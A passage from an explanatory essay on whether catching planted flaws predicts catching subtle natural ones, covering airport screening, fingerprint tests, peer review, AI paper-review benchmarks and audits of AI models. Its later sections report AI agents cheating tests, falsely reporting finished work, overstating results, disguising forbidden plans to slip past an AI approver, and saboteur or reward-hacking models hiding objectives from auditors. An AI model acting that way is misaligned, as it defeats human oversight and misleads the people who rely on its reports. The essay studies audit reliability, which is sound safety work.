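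The TSA then sent teams from headquarters to run the same scenarios as local staff. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) analysed thousands of these tests from 2017 and 2018. At passenger checkpoints, catch rates were consistently lower when the headquarters teams ran the tests, and the gap was larger than the TSA considered acceptable. In the tests that GAO's auditors watched, screeners passed every local test and failed many of the headquarters ones. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during tests. At another, a screener said colleagues often knew a test was under way because the testers always used the same bag.

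Tests of checked baggage didn't have this problem, possibly because the screeners often can't see the passengers and so can't recognise a tester. Local teams bought some of the parts for their test bags, so some of the differences at checkpoints may come from how difficult the tests were rather than from screeners recognising testers.

Screeners can recognise projected images too. In *How realistic is threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found that screeners considered only about two-thirds of the images realistic. The rest may be easy to spot because of something real weapons don't have, such as a visible flaw where the software pasted the item in. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who only ever sees projected threats may also assume that a bag is safe once the machine shows that it added nothing.

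### Did poor scores lead to action?

Poor scores usually had consequences for individual screeners. The European Union requires extra training for those who score below a threshold on projected images. TSA policy is similar, and managers at each airport are supposed to check the scores every month. But GAO found in 2016 that nearly 14% of airports had sent headquarters no scores in 2013, and that the TSA didn't analyse scores nationally. The TSA has since acted on GAO's recommendation to collect complete data.

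The TSA was slower to fix problems that went beyond one screener. GAO (2008) found that the agency had no systematic process for considering recommendations from covert tests. In 2015, the TSA created a process for resolving security vulnerabilities, and its inspectors submitted nine vulnerabilities they had found through covert testing. By September 2018, it hadn't formally resolved any of them. In some cases, officials took up to seven months to decide which office was responsible.

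The TSA also struggled to find out why screeners failed. Testers had to attribute each failure to the screener lacking knowledge, lacking skill, or not treating a procedure as important. In most of the failures GAO observed, testers chose the same cause, and they told GAO they did so by default after ruling out the other two. Without a reliable explanation, a manager can't tell whether a screener who missed an easy object would also miss a hard one, or what training would help.

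### Fingerprint tests that lawyers can pass

Fingerprint examiners compare marks from crime scenes with prints from known people. Laboratories routinely give them proficiency tests, often from a commercial supplier, and the examiners know they are being tested. Nearly everyone passes. Examiners cite their results in court as evidence of competence, and some people in the field cite the high pass rates as evidence that errors are rare.

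Three lawyers from the public defender's office in Chicago, none with formal training in comparing fingerprints, took the 2018 tests to see how hard they were. *Three Attorneys Participate in Fingerprint Proficiency Testing* (Max, Cavise and Gutierrez, 2019) reports that the lawyers gave the consensus answer in 33 of 36 comparisons (92%) and never matched a print to the wrong person. Defence lawyers have an interest in showing that the tests are easy, and three people are a tiny sample. But if untrained people can score 92%, a high score is weak evidence that an examiner can handle difficult prints.

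The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology had made a similar criticism in its 2016 report on forensic science. The council called for more realistic tests and for blind testing, in which examiners don't know which cases are tests. It quoted the president of the leading US test supplier as saying that "easy tests are favored by the community". Laboratories choose which tests to buy, and a failure can embarrass them in court, so a supplier that made its tests much harder might lose customers.

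Research on the tests partly supports their critics and partly counters them. *Latent Print Proficiency Testing* surveyed 198 examiners who had just taken a proficiency test. The prints were high quality, and the examiners found the test relatively easy but representative of their casework. The test did distinguish inexperienced examiners from the rest.

These findings are compatible with the lawyers' result. If most casework is easy, an easy test can represent it and still reveal little about the hard cases. If nearly all trained examiners score 100%, a score of 92% may be enough to identify a beginner. A low score would then be useful evidence that an examiner is weak, but a high score would not be useful evidence that the examiner can handle hard cases.

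### Blind tests in Houston

The Houston Forensic Science Center began blind testing its analysts in 2015. Its quality staff prepare cases with known answers and submit them as ordinary work. Callan Hundl and colleagues reported in 2020 that the centre had submitted 973 blind samples by 2018, across several disciplines including drugs, firearms and fingerprints. Analysts completed 901 and identified only 51 as tests, or about 6%. Some analysts may have had suspicions that they didn't report, but these tests were much better concealed than a test bag that every screener recognises.

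In *Latent print quality in blind proficiency testing* (2021), Gardner and Neuman studied 376 fingerprints from 144 of the centre's blind cases. The prints varied much more than those in the commercial tests. According to CSAFE's summary of the study, *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2025), software rated each print from 0 to 100. The researchers called prints above 65 "Good", those from 45 to 65 "Bad", and the rest "Ugly". The average score was 53.4, and the prints were spread evenly across the three groups.

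The examiners never matched a print to the wrong person, but the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 1%, even if all 376 prints had given them a chance to make one. Other errors were more common. Examiners search for a print in a database that returns a list of possible matches. When the right person was in the database, the list included them only 41.7% of the time. An examiner can't pick somebody who isn't on the list, so a low catch rate in these tests could come from the search rather than the examiner's judgement.

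Gardner and Neuman (2023) report in *Perceptions of blind proficiency testing among latent print examiners* that other laboratories have been slow to adopt blind testing, although interest is growing and some now use it in almost every discipline.

In the Houston study, the software's ratings of print quality were also significantly related to whether examiners reached the right answer. So a laboratory can grade its tests by difficulty before any examiner sees them. It can then report results separately for easy and hard prints, as GAO wanted the FAA to do for guns and bombs. Research auditors have no comparable software for rating how hard a badly controlled experiment is to spot, so they would first have to try each flaw on a panel of reviewers.

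## Do reviewers who catch obvious planted flaws in research and AI models catch subtle ones?

Medical journals have tested large panels of their reviewers with planted flaws, mostly to find out how well peer review works. AI researchers now run similar tests on language models that review papers, and on auditors who look for faults planted in an AI model. Few of these tests were designed to compare easy flaws with hard ones, but several have enough published results to do so.

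### How many planted flaws do journal reviewers catch?

Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998), in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, wrote a fictitious report of a migraine drug trial and sent it to the reviewers of a journal of emergency medicine. They planted ten major errors, which undermined the study's conclusions, and 13 minor ones. Of the 203 people who reviewed it, 199 made a clear recommendation:

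| Recommendation | Reviewers | Major errors caught | Minor errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 15 | 17% | 12% |
| Revise | 67 | 30% | 22% |
| Reject | 117 | 39% | 25% |

"Major" and "minor" describe how much an error matters, not how hard it is to find. Every group caught a larger share of the major errors, so the minor ones were harder, contrary to what an auditor might assume from the labels. Some reviewers may have noticed minor errors but not mentioned them once they had a reason to reject the paper, much as the accountants in the spreadsheet experiment ignored misspellings.

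The groups of reviewers that caught more major errors also caught more minor ones. In all three groups, the odds of catching a major error were 1.5 to 1.9 times the odds of catching a minor one. This is roughly what we would expect if catching both kinds took the same skill and minor errors were harder to catch by a fixed amount. But the groups were based on recommendations that reviewers chose after looking for errors, and group averages can't show how closely each reviewer's two catch rates matched.

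Reviewers for other journals did about as badly. Godlee, Gale and Martyn planted eight weaknesses in a paper that the *BMJ* had accepted, and the 221 people who reviewed it mentioned two on average (*Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, 1998). Schroter, Black and colleagues sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third (*What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?*, 2008).

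Some of these reviewers had training between the first and second papers. In an earlier report on the same experiment, they found about three of the nine major errors after the training, compared with two for the untrained group, but the advantage had disappeared six months later. An organisation that trained its reviewers and audited them the following week would therefore overestimate how well they would perform months later.

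Under the Rasch model, a planted error that 29% of reviewers catch provides about four times as much information about a reviewer's skill as a swapped label that 95% catch. The journals' errors were therefore fairly good for measuring skill. But none of these experiments included a set of errors that nearly everyone caught, so they can't show whether catching easy errors predicts catching hard ones.

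### How AI researchers plant errors in papers

Testing hundreds of people is slow, so most recent experiments test language models. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) also used models to plant the errors. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 list the main claims of 623 papers accepted at a machine learning conference, then rewrite passages so that a claim no longer held. Human annotators checked 58 of the resulting errors and judged 57 of them valid.

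The same two models then each discarded any error that they judged too easy or that a fresh copy of the model found when asked to look. Gemini kept 39% of its errors and GPT-5 kept 7%. The final benchmark has 713 altered papers, including some pairs made from the same original. GPT-5 was the best of five models at finding the errors, locating 39% of them when it could point to up to ten passages per paper.

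Xi and colleagues' filter rejected as easy more than nine in ten of the errors GPT-5 wrote. Without it, the scores would presumably have been much higher. A catch rate on planted errors therefore depends a great deal on the choices of whoever plants them.

In *PaperAudit-Bench*, Tu, Ma and colleagues (2026) removed implausible errors instead of easy ones. Eight models each planted 10 to 20 errors per paper in 220 conference papers. The errors fell into eight categories, from broken logic in the method to invented references. Ten models, seven of which had also planted errors, then read altered papers and listed any problems they found.

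*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) used worked solutions to difficult questions instead of whole papers. Some errors are natural, such as language models' mistakes on medical exam questions. Others are planted, such as those in flawed solutions that experts wrote for science questions and models wrote for mathematics questions. The best model explained 80% of the natural medical errors, 87% of the planted mathematical ones and 69% of the planted scientific ones. The comparison isn't clean because the subjects differ, but planted errors clearly aren't always easier.

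A model got credit for explaining an error only if it identified the same fault as the experts. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at judging whether a solution was flawed, but worse at identifying the flaw. An auditor who counts every rejected report as a catch will also credit reviewers who rejected it for the wrong reason.

### How models do on natural errors

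*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPOT, a benchmark of 91 natural errors from 83 papers that the papers' own authors had acknowledged. The benchmark is small because such errors are hard to find. The best of ten models, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of the errors. Only 6% of the problems it reported matched a known error, and Son and colleagues think very few of the rest were real errors that everyone had missed.

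Gemini 2.5 Pro took all three tests of whole papers:

| Errors | Origin | Caught by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| PaperAudit-Bench, written by GPT-5 | Planted | 58% |
| PaperAudit-Bench, written by GLM-4.6 | Planted | 31% |
| FLAWS | Planted, with easy errors removed | 20% |
| SPOT | Natural | 10% |

Predicting the last figure from the first would give an answer wrong by a factor of nearly six. Some of the difference comes from the scoring rules, since a model must give both the right location and the right description to score on SPOT. Selection also contributes, because SPOT's errors had already got past the people who wrote the papers and, in many cases, journal reviewers. Duplicated figures, which Gemini never found, make up 27 of the 91 errors, but they don't explain the low score, because Gemini caught only 7% of the 48 errors that a reader could find from the text alone.

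### Do the same models do best on easy and hard errors?

In PaperAudit-Bench, models that caught more of the easy errors also tended to catch more of the hard ones. On average, the ten models tested caught 41% of the errors GPT-5 wrote, which were the easiest, and 23% of those GLM-4.6 wrote, which were the hardest. The rank correlation between the models' scores on the two sets is 0.88. GPT-5 and GLM-4.6 were also among the ten models tested, and leaving them out lowers the correlation only to 0.85.

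This relationship is much closer than researchers found among radiologists or proofreaders, partly because the ten models differed so much in ability. The best caught 72% of the easier errors and the worst 16%. Colleagues on the same team would differ less, so auditors comparing them would probably find a weaker correlation.

How readily a model reports problems also affects how many errors it catches. GPT-5 caught the most errors in both sets, which Tu and colleagues attribute partly to its long lists of findings. Doubao-Seed-1.6 reported far fewer problems and caught 27% of the errors GPT-5 wrote, but 70% of what it reported matched a planted error, compared with 56% for GPT-5. In a separate test, they gave models single sections of papers, most with one planted error. When each model could report only one problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro narrowly beat Claude Sonnet 4.5, by 48% to 46%. With no limit,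 Claude won by 82% to 75%.

The same thing seems to have happened in FLAWS. When the five models could each point to up to ten passages, they ranked in the same order on the errors Gemini wrote as on the slightly harder ones GPT-5 wrote, a rank correlation of 1. But the top two models usually listed nine passages, and the others only four or five. Counting only each model's first three passages removes most of this advantage, and the correlation falls to 0.6. Two random orderings of five models would agree at least that well about one time in six.

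Even where the order holds, the size of the drop varies. Between the easiest and hardest sets in PaperAudit-Bench, the odds of catching an error fell by a factor of 3.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 1.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A researcher who applied Claude's drop to Gemini would have predicted that Gemini would catch 45% of the hardest errors, but it caught 31%.

In one of Recchia and colleagues' tests, scores fell by more similar amounts for people and models. Models and human experts read arguments about whether a computer program was correct and had to explain what was wrong with the bad ones. On the standard set, the best model explained 77% of the flaws and the experts 60%. On a harder set, where each argument reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning, the best model explained 40% and the experts 26%. These drops are about 1.6 in log-odds for the best model and 1.4 for the experts,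 and the models ranked in much the same order on both sets. Something similar could happen in research review, where a correct conclusion gives the reviewer less reason to question how the author reached it.

The order does not hold when the errors require different abilities. Son and colleagues ran each model on SPOT eight times and used the results to estimate what share of the errors it would find in four attempts. By this measure, o3 found 63% of the errors in equations and proofs, while GPT-4.1 found fewer than 5%. GPT-4.1 found 44% of the duplicated figures, and o3 found none.

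It is harder to say whether the ranking on planted errors carries over to natural ones. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B were tested on both PaperAudit-Bench and the text-only part of SPOT, and their ranking reversed. Gemini caught more of the planted errors in seven of the eight sets, while Qwen caught 15% of the natural errors to Gemini's 7%. However, Qwen reasoned step by step in SPOT but not in PaperAudit-Bench, so the reversal may come more from the settings than from the errors. *SciCoQA* (2026) could allow a better comparison because it contains both natural mismatches between papers and their code and similar ones that GPT-5 wrote.

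### Which types of error do models miss?

Tu and colleagues also broke down their results by type. These are the shares that two models caught in a single reading, when GPT-5 had planted all the errors:

| Type of planted error | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Broken logic in the method | 58% | 78% |
| Flawed experimental protocol | 55% | 76% |
| Altered evidence | 54% | 69% |
| Invented reference | 57% | 65% |
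| Inconsistency with the context | 52% | 65% |
| Missing ethical disclosure | 56% | 61% |
| Distorted claim | 49% | 59% |
| Exaggerated rhetoric | 42% | 45% |

Broken logic was the easiest type for both models, although people checking spreadsheets and students reading for contradictions often miss such errors. The models did poorly on different types. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 46% of the exaggerations that o4-mini had planted but only 25% of the flawed protocols. The two models may differ in which errors they detect, or o4-mini may write subtler protocol flaws and more obvious exaggerations than GPT-5 does.

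Detection rates also depend heavily on the instructions. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 115 papers with one planted error each, but asked for a full review instead of a list of errors. The best system mentioned 27% of the errors. It had noted some of the others while reading but left them out of its review, so an editor would not have seen them. Xi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 struggled to find flaws when asked to review a paper and did better when asked specifically for errors.

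*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test that, unlike these experiments, deliberately varies difficulty within each type of error. The researchers take papers in astrophysics and machine learning and plant subtle, clear and blatant versions of four types of error in each, spread over three copies so that no copy has more than four errors. They also give the reviewer an untouched copy to measure false alarms. They acknowledge that the labels are comparable only within a type, so a "subtle" wrong citation may be easier to find than a "clear" mathematical error.

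### Results for the newest models

Much of this evidence comes from older models, and newer ones catch far more. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes an expert comparison of human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. GPT-5.2 scored 60% on a measure of correct, important and well-supported criticisms, compared with 48% for the top-rated human reviews.

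*K2-Horizon* (2026) reports a test of 11 models on 200 papers with 717 known issues. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found 77% of the issues, but it found every issue in only 46% of the papers and gave the right severity and classification for only 42% of the issues. Exaggeration was again among the hard issues. The average model found 35% of the places where the prose claimed too much, compared with 50% of the issues in formal results such as theorems. Of the 717 issues, all 11 models found the same 32 and missed the same 72.

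Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested recent models and two commercial review tools on them. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, though Litvak didn't measure false alarms. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, made by deleting information from a paper instead of inserting a mistake. The forgotten discount in the museum program was also an omission, and no mutant could imitate it. An auditor who only inserts errors could therefore report an excellent catch rate for reviewers who never notice what a paper leaves out, such as a missing control.

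Pooling worked well here because the systems missed different errors, but other groups of reviewers may miss the same ones. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a panel of nine model judges that shared so many mistakes that it was equivalent to about two independent votes. Adding similar reviewers to such a panel would do little to catch the errors they all find hard.

### Faults planted in AI models

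Researchers have also planted faults in AI models and asked auditors to find them, which comes closer to Gil's proposed test of safety researchers. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective. The fourth team was the only one that couldn't see the model's internal parameters or training data, so it may have failed more from lack of access than from lack of skill.

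With only four teams, the catch rate could be anywhere from 19% to 99%. All four also examined the same flaw, so their results don't show whether teams that find obvious flaws also find subtle ones. Once a team has been told the answer, it can't be tested on that model again.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) avoided these problems in *AuditBench* by using an AI auditor, which they could run as often as they liked. They trained 56 versions of a language model, four for each of 14 undesirable behaviours, and trained each version not to admit to its behaviour. The auditor, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about what was wrong. It succeeded if any guess was right. Using only ordinary conversation, it succeeded in 35.5% of attempts.

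The auditor's success depended heavily on how overt the behaviour was. Sheshadri and colleagues report that it reliably identified flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form emotional bonds, which some models showed in nearly every conversation. It often failed when the behaviour appeared only in certain situations. One model praised everything Anthropic's researchers showed it but treated everybody else normally, and another subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. An auditor that never mentions working at Anthropic won't see the first behaviour, however good its judgement, just as a fuzzer can't find bugs in code it never reaches.

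Different methods also found different faults. The researchers gave the auditor transcripts from Petri, an automated tool that puts a model through a wide range of test conversations, and compared the results with ordinary conversation:

| Planted behaviour | Found by conversation alone | Found with Petri's transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds information to protect animals | 60 of 64 attempts | 37 of 64 |
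| Agrees with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 |

Conversation alone would have looked better in an audit that planted only the first behaviour, and Petri in one that planted only the second. Over all 14 behaviours, conversation alone did slightly better (35.5% to 30.9%).

Rank prediction fails most clearly across models that the researchers trained in different ways. The same 14 behaviours were much easier to find after some kinds of training than others. Averaged over all the auditing methods, the auditor succeeded 51% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22% on the hardest. Tools that inspect a model's internal workings raised the auditor's success rate from 40% to 47% on the easiest group but lowered it by about four percentage points on the hardest. With the best tool overall, the auditor found 87% of the behaviours in the easiest group, but in the hardest group no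 tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

A laboratory that picked its tools by testing them on the easy models would therefore have picked several that made its auditor worse at the difficult cases. Sheshadri and colleagues think some tools hurt the auditor's performance by distracting it, so that it followed false leads instead of asking its own questions. They advise testing tools on models trained in many different ways, because nobody knows which best resembles a future model with a natural fault. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones, since training a model on one narrow behaviour tends to leave clear traces inside it.

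### Anthropic's test with overt saboteurs

Anthropic's paper *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) tested the audit the company runs before releasing a model. The team trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and prepared two harmless models for comparison. Petri produced about 2,100 test transcripts for each model. A researcher who didn't know which models were which then had two hours to study the results.

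The researcher classified all five models correctly, giving each of the three saboteurs a probability above 97% of being a saboteur and both harmless models a probability below 50%. Guessing by coin toss would get all five right about one time in 32. But with only three saboteurs tested, the true catch rate on saboteurs like these could be as low as 29%.

The automated part of the audit did worse. Its summary report and average scores exposed only the most blatant saboteur. The researchers had generated the other two models' training examples with instructions to be subtle, though both models still sabotaged openly some of the time. Petri nearly always flagged the individual transcripts that showed this, but the evidence got lost when the system summarised thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The human auditor found the evidence by reading the transcripts with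 the most worrying scores. So even among overt saboteurs, catching the easiest one didn't mean the automated system would report the other two.

If the audit had missed these models, Anthropic would have had good reason to doubt that it could catch a saboteur that tried to hide. From the audit's success, Treutlein and colleagues conclude only that it would probably detect current Claude models if they were overtly trying to sabotage Anthropic. They expect it to be much harder to catch a model whose sabotage looks like honest mistakes, because an auditor might have to compare its average performance across many tasks instead of finding one damning transcript. They haven't seen their automated auditors do this effectively. A model might also behave well whenever it recognised an audit, and the three saboteurs weren't trained to conceal their sabotage.

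## What changes when the errors come from an AI trained to satisfy its reviewers?

Errors in AI-written research may become harder to see as reviewers learn to spot others like them, which doesn't happen with cancers and radiologists. Companies train language models on people's judgements of their output, so training tends to remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave those they overlook. An organisation's reviewers could then catch planted errors as well as ever while catching natural ones much less often.

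### The argument from the UK AI Security Institute

Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the institute make this argument in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps produce the evidence that the next generation is safe. They argue that this evidence could be badly misleading even if the agents aren't scheming. Alignment research includes tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding whether good behaviour in a test implies good behaviour in use.

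Human researchers make errors on these tasks too. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect that reviewers will miss more of the AI's errors:

- Training for approval leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch.
- AI systems make mistakes that people wouldn't make, so reviewers may not think to look for them.
- Some AI research may rest on arguments that people can't follow.
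- Agents that share weights and training data will tend to make the same errors, so many papers can be wrong together.

Agents can also produce far more research than people can, which puts reviewers under pressure to read it quickly. In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose a missed error. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research can't rely on this, because the experiment that exposes the error might be the release of a dangerous system.

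### What training removes

A common way to train for approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. Errors that people notice lower an answer's score, so the model becomes less likely to repeat them, but training does not discourage errors that nobody notices.

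Suppose a batch of AI-written reports contains 100 errors. Reviewers catch 95% of the 80 easy ones and 30% of the 20 hard ones, or 82 in total. If training then removes the kinds of error they caught, the next batch contains 4 easy errors and 14 hard ones. At the same rates, reviewers catch about 8 of these 18, or 44%.

| | Easy errors | Hard errors | Caught | Missed | Catch rate | Score on planted easy errors |
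|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 82 | 18 | 82% | 95% |
| After one round | 4 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 44% | 95% |
| After two rounds | 0.2 | 9.8 | 3 | 7 | 31% | 95% |

The audit score stays at 95% because the reviewers haven't changed. They would still catch nearly every swapped label, but the reports hardly contain any.

As with Mills's method, a manager who applied the planted catch rate to natural errors would underestimate the misses. At a 95% catch rate, the 82 errors caught in the first batch would imply about 4 misses instead of the actual 18, and the 8 caught in the second would imply less than half an error missed instead of the actual 10.

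Even 44% is probably optimistic, because it is calculated as if reviewers missed the four surviving easy errors by bad luck and would normally catch errors like them. If those errors survived because they are in an appendix that nobody opens, reviewers will miss them again. If every miss had a lasting cause like this, the catch rate on the second batch would be zero.

On the other hand, the second batch is better than the first, since only 10 errors get through instead of 18. The catch rate can fall while the research improves, and removing visible errors is one purpose of training. Training does harm if it replaces visible errors with hidden ones. For example, a model that can't design a proper control might learn to write a convincing paragraph about why the experiment doesn't need one. If more than about 11 of the 82 caught errors turned into hard ones, more errors would get through than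 before training. The same would happen if the organisation responded by producing twice as many reports.

### Does training for approval make errors harder to catch?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two language models that are tiny by today's standards. One answered questions about long passages and the other wrote programs. People then judged whether the output was correct, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made their wrong answers more convincing:

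| Task | Wrong answers caught before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, trained on judgements of similar answers | 59% | 35% |
| Questions, trained on general user preferences | 53% | 30% |
| Programs | 70% | 52% |

These figures cover only the problems that both versions of a model got wrong, so the trained models weren't simply failing on harder problems.

The programming experiment closely resembles the worked example. In a pilot study, evaluators usually checked a program by writing two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing each problem's two simplest tests. Before training, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, some wrong programs passed every test the evaluator wrote. The trained model also made fewer of the common errors evaluators looked for, and its programs were harder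 to read. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 27% of the full set, while the untrained model's program passed 58% of the full set.

This was influential evidence for the first premise, but in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the code for the question-answering half. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the code cut them off after fewer than 500, so the model usually hadn't received the part that contained the answer. The model that scored its answers was given none of the passage. Since neither could tell right answers from wrong ones, training could do little except make the arguments more persuasive. When the critics supplied the full text and used a newer model, accuracy rose along with the score.

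Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the evaluation with people. The original team replied that developers often cut off long texts, and that real evaluators can't always check a long source either. The bugs undermine the claim that ordinary training has this effect, but they make the experiment a fairly good model of a reviewer who doesn't open the code or data, so she can reward only how the report reads.

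Later work using different measures supports the general worry. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers that received a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. In one set of tests, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language measured, including unverified claims and technically true statements that give a false impression. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes conditions under which people's preferences push a model towards uncritical agreement. Neither result shows how often an expert would miss a badly controlled experiment.

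Wen and colleagues also found that a probe, a tool that checks a model's internal activity for signs of a fault, worked much worse on natural faults than on planted ones. In earlier work, other researchers had deliberately trained a model to write flawed programs, and a probe could tell its flawed programs from its sound ones almost perfectly. A similar probe did little better than chance on the model that had become misleading through RLHF.

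### Errors in research run by AI agents

Recent experiments show what kinds of errors AI agents make when they do research by themselves. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a conference.

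The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers earned clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' main errors were in judgement. They tested ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped the ideas when the tests failed, and presented the inconclusive results as real findings. Swapped labels would poorly represent errors like these.

The reviewers easily saw that the papers were bad, so AI research errors aren't generally invisible yet. But these reviewers had spent months on the same questions and knew that an AI had written the papers, advantages an ordinary reviewer wouldn't have.

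AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections while the agents were still working, and never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of changing their experiments. Training for approval could go wrong in this way, with criticism changing the text but not fixing the error. In this case the caveats didn't win approval, and the human reviewers complained that the writing was dense and unclear.

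*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents overstated what they had achieved. The agents had to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that they hadn't seen. Their best attempt produced 15% of the improvement that the paper's technique did. Epoch AI could tell that the agents' claims were overstated because it measured the improvement, which someone reading only the agents' write-ups couldn't do.

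Bowkis and colleagues cite similar behaviour on ordinary programming. When a coding task was impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of attempts. They acknowledge that many of these errors are still fairly easy to catch. Newer models still need review. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

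People can also misjudge a long series of AI experiments. One team of alignment researchers had small groups of Claude agents compete for the top of a leaderboard, usually for about 16 hours. After one run, the researcher in charge reported that every agent had stayed focused and done valuable work. But when the team questioned copies of the agents from different points in the run, it learned that one had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor. Another had submitted more than ten nearly identical entries, hoping one would get a lucky score. The researcher dismissed a different run as worthless and missed some real research in it. The agents' descriptions of their work also became harder to understand as the runs went on.

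### Mistakes that people wouldn't make

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that tests whether a model is scheming and names the file `scheming_test.py`. If the model can see the name, it can detect that it is being tested and may behave better than usual. A human researcher probably wouldn't do this, so a reviewer might never think to check. Models can also pick up much subtler clues, such as who wrote a piece of text. Human auditors are unlikely to plant errors that reveal such clues, because they tend to plant mistakes they can imagine somebody making.

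But strange errors can also attract attention. R&D World quotes David Africa, a reviewer in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, who called the agents' choices "bizarre, and hard to understand" and became more suspicious because of it. This premise therefore depends partly on the premise about training. If developers train agents on reviewers' reactions, the training should remove the oddities that reviewers notice and leave the rest.

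There is less evidence about arguments that nobody can follow, which Bowkis and colleagues present as a problem that much more capable systems would raise. Such arguments might use unfamiliar concepts, or patterns that an AI has found in more data than anyone could read. Proof-checking software can confirm that a mathematical conclusion follows even when no person can understand the proof, but people would still have to judge whether the theorem describes the real system. Planted errors would be little help with such arguments, because an auditor who can't follow an argument can't be sure that her change makes it wrong.

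### When a benchmark does the checking

Reviewers' blind spots matter less if something else decides whether the research succeeded. Chen, Wen and Kirchner draw this contrast with Bowkis and colleagues explicitly in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), which reports work from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods to fix ten faults in small language models, such as deception and flattery, and a separate program scored the results on benchmarks.

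For all ten faults, the agents' best method beat the untrained model on a benchmark they had never seen. The improvements also held on larger models and, in nearly every case, in open-ended test conversations. For the seven faults where experienced safety researchers had proposed ideas, the agents' best method always beat the best human idea. This comparison favours the agents, because the humans couldn't refine their ideas and each of the agents' best methods was chosen from roughly 150. Still, the results are good evidence that AI can do useful alignment research when success is measurable.

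A benchmark also misses some errors, and a search for high scores can favour the errors it misses. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities. One check was a 200-question test of following instructions, which could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. The winning methods lowered the score on this test for all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop on its own could have been chance, so all the methods passed. But chance is unlikely to explain a drop in all ten cases, so the methods probably did make the models worse at following instructions. This could have happened without the agents intending it, because the scoring didn't discourage drops that the check couldn't detect.

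The agents also sometimes cheated. An AI monitor searched the records of all 1,601 attempts and confirmed cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent retrained the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In eight, an agent disguised a forbidden plan to try to get it past the AI that approved proposals. None of these became a winning method. The monitor may have missed other cases, although Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

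### Errors that many papers share

Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in 10 billion. But if they share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all ten are wrong if it is false, that chance is at least 5%. Bowkis and colleagues worry that people will treat AI-written papers as more independent than they are. Readers can then be far too confident in the combined conclusion, even when every paper states its own uncertainty correctly.

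The agents in Chen and colleagues' study used the same basic technique in 98% of their methods for flattery and 95% of their methods for power-seeking. A weakness in the technique would affect nearly all of those methods. Using a different company's model may not help much. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in place of Anthropic's model, the new model made nearly all the same kinds of mistake.

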